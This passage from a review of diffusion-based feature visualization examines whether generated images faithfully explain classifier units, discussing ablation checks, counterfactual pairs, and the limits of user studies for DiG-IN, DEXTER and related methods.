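Now suppose the cloth produces a response of 6 because its stripes fill the whole picture. The ratio of zebras to cloth becomes 9 · exp(−β). Zebras still make up 77% of the pictures with β = 1, but 31% with β = 3. Strong guidance can therefore reveal that the unit prefers plain stripes, but it also moves the pictures further from natural images, which the generator was supposed to prevent.

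Zhou and colleagues call a set of images faithful if its average activation is high and interpretable if it stays close to natural images. The zebra images score well on both measures, so they can't detect the problem.

### Ways to check

One check is to remove parts of the picture and measure the unit's response again. The table gives invented responses for two units whose visualizations would both show a zebra.

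| Picture | Unit for stripes | Unit for whole zebras |
|---|---|---|
| Generated zebra | 8 | 8 |
| The same animal without stripes | 1 | 3 |
| The same stripes without the animal | 8 | 2 |

Removing the animal distinguishes the two units, but removing the stripes doesn't, because it lowers both responses. The researcher has to think of the right edit, and if a unit responds to either of two things, its response may hardly change when only one is removed. The check is still worth doing because it measures the network under study directly. But it would work just as well on a photograph of a zebra, so it gives no reason to generate the picture.

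Another check is to compare a picture that raises the unit's response with one that lowers it. DiG-IN first finds the noise and prompts that reproduce a real photograph, then changes them to raise or lower the response, with a penalty for altering the main object. For a unit that earlier researchers had linked to the background of "fiddler crab" photographs, raising the response made the sand more prominent and lowering it removed the sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" also changed greatly, even though the crab itself hardly changed.

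Such a pair is more informative than a single picture, because whatever stays the same in both images can't account for the difference in response. But the penalty forces most of the change into the background, so the pair can't show whether the unit also responds to the crab. The generator must also replace the sand with something, and that replacement could lower the response. Gu and colleagues came closest to testing how informative such pairs are. Their strengthened and weakened images raised an AI judge's accuracy by only about one point.

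A related experiment is more convincing because its result isn't what people would expect to see. Augustin and colleagues edited pictures of a fireboat and an alligator to increase the activation along a direction that contributes to the "great white shark" output. The surface of the water changed, and the classifier predicted "great white shark" although no part of a shark had appeared, so the generator can't have misled anyone by adding one.

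DEXTER's checks are weaker on this point. In one, the team started the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the category "tiger". The classifier recognized 76.8% of the resulting pictures, about the same as the 75.4% without a misleading word. The search can evidently recover from a bad start, but even the right word doesn't control what else Stable Diffusion draws with the tiger.

In the other check, the team took the main visual cue from each of DEXTER's reports and added it to a prompt with the category's name. Recognition rose from 64.7% to 81.1% on average, with gains in 20 of the 30 categories and losses in three. Some of this gain may come from clearer prompts, since a cue that leads Stable Diffusion to draw the right object would help even if the classifier ignored the cue. For example, "puck" and "space bar" are ambiguous names, and their recognition rates rose from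 0 to 79% and from 6 to 57%.

The best remedy is to treat the synthetic picture as a hypothesis and test it on photographs. DiG-IN's pictures suggested that a classifier based on CLIP labels waffles as "waffle iron" and stone bridges as "steel arch bridge". Augustin and colleagues searched a collection of billions of web images and found real examples of the same errors. CLIP had also labelled 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges. A researcher could test the zebra unit in the same way, with photographs of striped cloth and of horses.

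The generator only has to suggest ideas that the top photographs don't, so it needn't be faithful. But this approach can still miss things that the generator can't draw. When Augustin and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a Clumber, a breed of spaniel, it drew a person, and the optimization didn't produce the dog.

### What participants were asked

Augustin and colleagues tested DiG-IN with 30 unpaid volunteers, but only on edits that change a photograph from one category to another, such as a church into a mosque. They compared it with DVCE, an earlier diffusion method, on 30 randomly selected edits for which both methods had reached at least 80% confidence in the new category. Each volunteer judged between one and 30 of the edits.

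| Judgement | DVCE | DiG-IN |
|---|---|---|
| Looks realistic | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| Shows meaningful features of the new category | 63.7% | 81.3% |
| Changes mainly the object | 73.8% | 89.1% |
| Better overall | 18.1% | 59.5% |

The remaining 22.5% of overall judgements were ties. DiG-IN clearly makes better-looking edits, but the volunteers didn't see any of its pictures of individual units. They saw four training photographs of the new category as a guide to what it looks like, not as a competing explanation.

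DEXTER's study did concern units inside a network. Carnemolla and colleagues recruited 100 workers on Mechanical Turk and showed each of them 15 generated pictures, each beside a photograph with the area that matters to the unit marked in red. Participants chose what the two had in common, such as shape, colour, texture, meaning or context, or answered "none". The pictures came from DEXTER or from DiffExplainer, an earlier method by some of the same researchers that directly optimizes the numbers representing the prompt instead of choosing words.

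Participants answered "none" less often for DEXTER than for DiffExplainer and more often saw a similarity in meaning or context. For DiffExplainer, they more often named shape, colour or texture. The difference was significant (p = 0.032), but it doesn't show which method explains the units better. If a unit responds only to stripes, for example, a picture with the right texture and no animal explains it better than a zebra that matches the photograph in meaning.

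The same workers rated DEXTER's written reports about whether two age classifiers had a gender bias, and gave them an average of 4.0 out of 5. The workers already knew which classifier had been trained on biased data, so their ratings don't show that the reports would have revealed the bias to someone who didn't know about it.

Neither study asked participants to predict a unit's response or included a group that saw only natural exemplars as the explanation. In DEXTER's study, as in VITAL's ratings, photographs were the standard for judging the synthetic pictures. A prediction task is feasible even in a small study like the one by Chiaburu and colleagues, in which people saw only five marked photographs per unit.

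### When the diffusion model is the network under study

The attribution problem takes a different form when researchers want to explain the generator itself. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, visualize sparse-autoencoder units inside a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained further on pictures in 50 artistic styles. The procedure is:

1. Find up to three points in the denoising process at which the unit is most often among the 20 most active.
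2. Let the model draw a picture while adding the unit's direction to the layer's activations. This is called steering.
3. Use the latent of the steered picture as the seed, and change it over 100 steps to raise the unit's response at one of those points.
4. Decode the result and show it next to dataset examples and steered pictures.

Noise can be added to the latent before each step so that the latent resembles what the model normally receives at that point. This improved the pictures for some units and worsened them for others, so the researchers tried each unit with and without the noise and kept the better picture.

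Without the steered seed, the optimization ended in high-frequency noise for every unit tested. But steering shows what a unit causes the model to draw, which may differ from what activates the unit. A unit that responds to stripes might lead later layers to draw a zebra, and the optimization would then start from the zebra. So even though the method uses no outside network, the viewer still can't be sure why the zebra is there.

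In the paper's main example, the optimized pictures for one unit show strokes running from top left to bottom right. The steered pictures used as seeds show no such pattern, so the seed can't explain it. The unit's dataset examples have very different subjects but share the same diagonal composition, which would be easy to overlook. The optimized pictures reached an activation of 10.6, compared with a usual maximum of 3 to 4. For another unit, the optimized pictures show human figures at two of the three points, and at the third they look much like the steered seed.

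Szokalski and Modrzejewski evaluated all of this by eye, without participants. They chose the settings that looked best on the first 30 sparse-autoencoder units and on 30 ordinary channels. For one unit, stronger random transformations turned a muddy texture into cables, which also appear in the unit's dataset examples. If researchers choose settings because the pictures look more meaningful, later agreement with the examples is weaker evidence that the method works.

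Showing dataset examples alongside the synthetic picture lets viewers check it, but may not help them understand the unit. In 2021, people who saw a mixed display did no better than those who saw only photographs. The diagonal unit would be a good test of whether optimized pictures add anything to a full set of dataset examples, because the examples alone don't make it obvious what the unit responds to.
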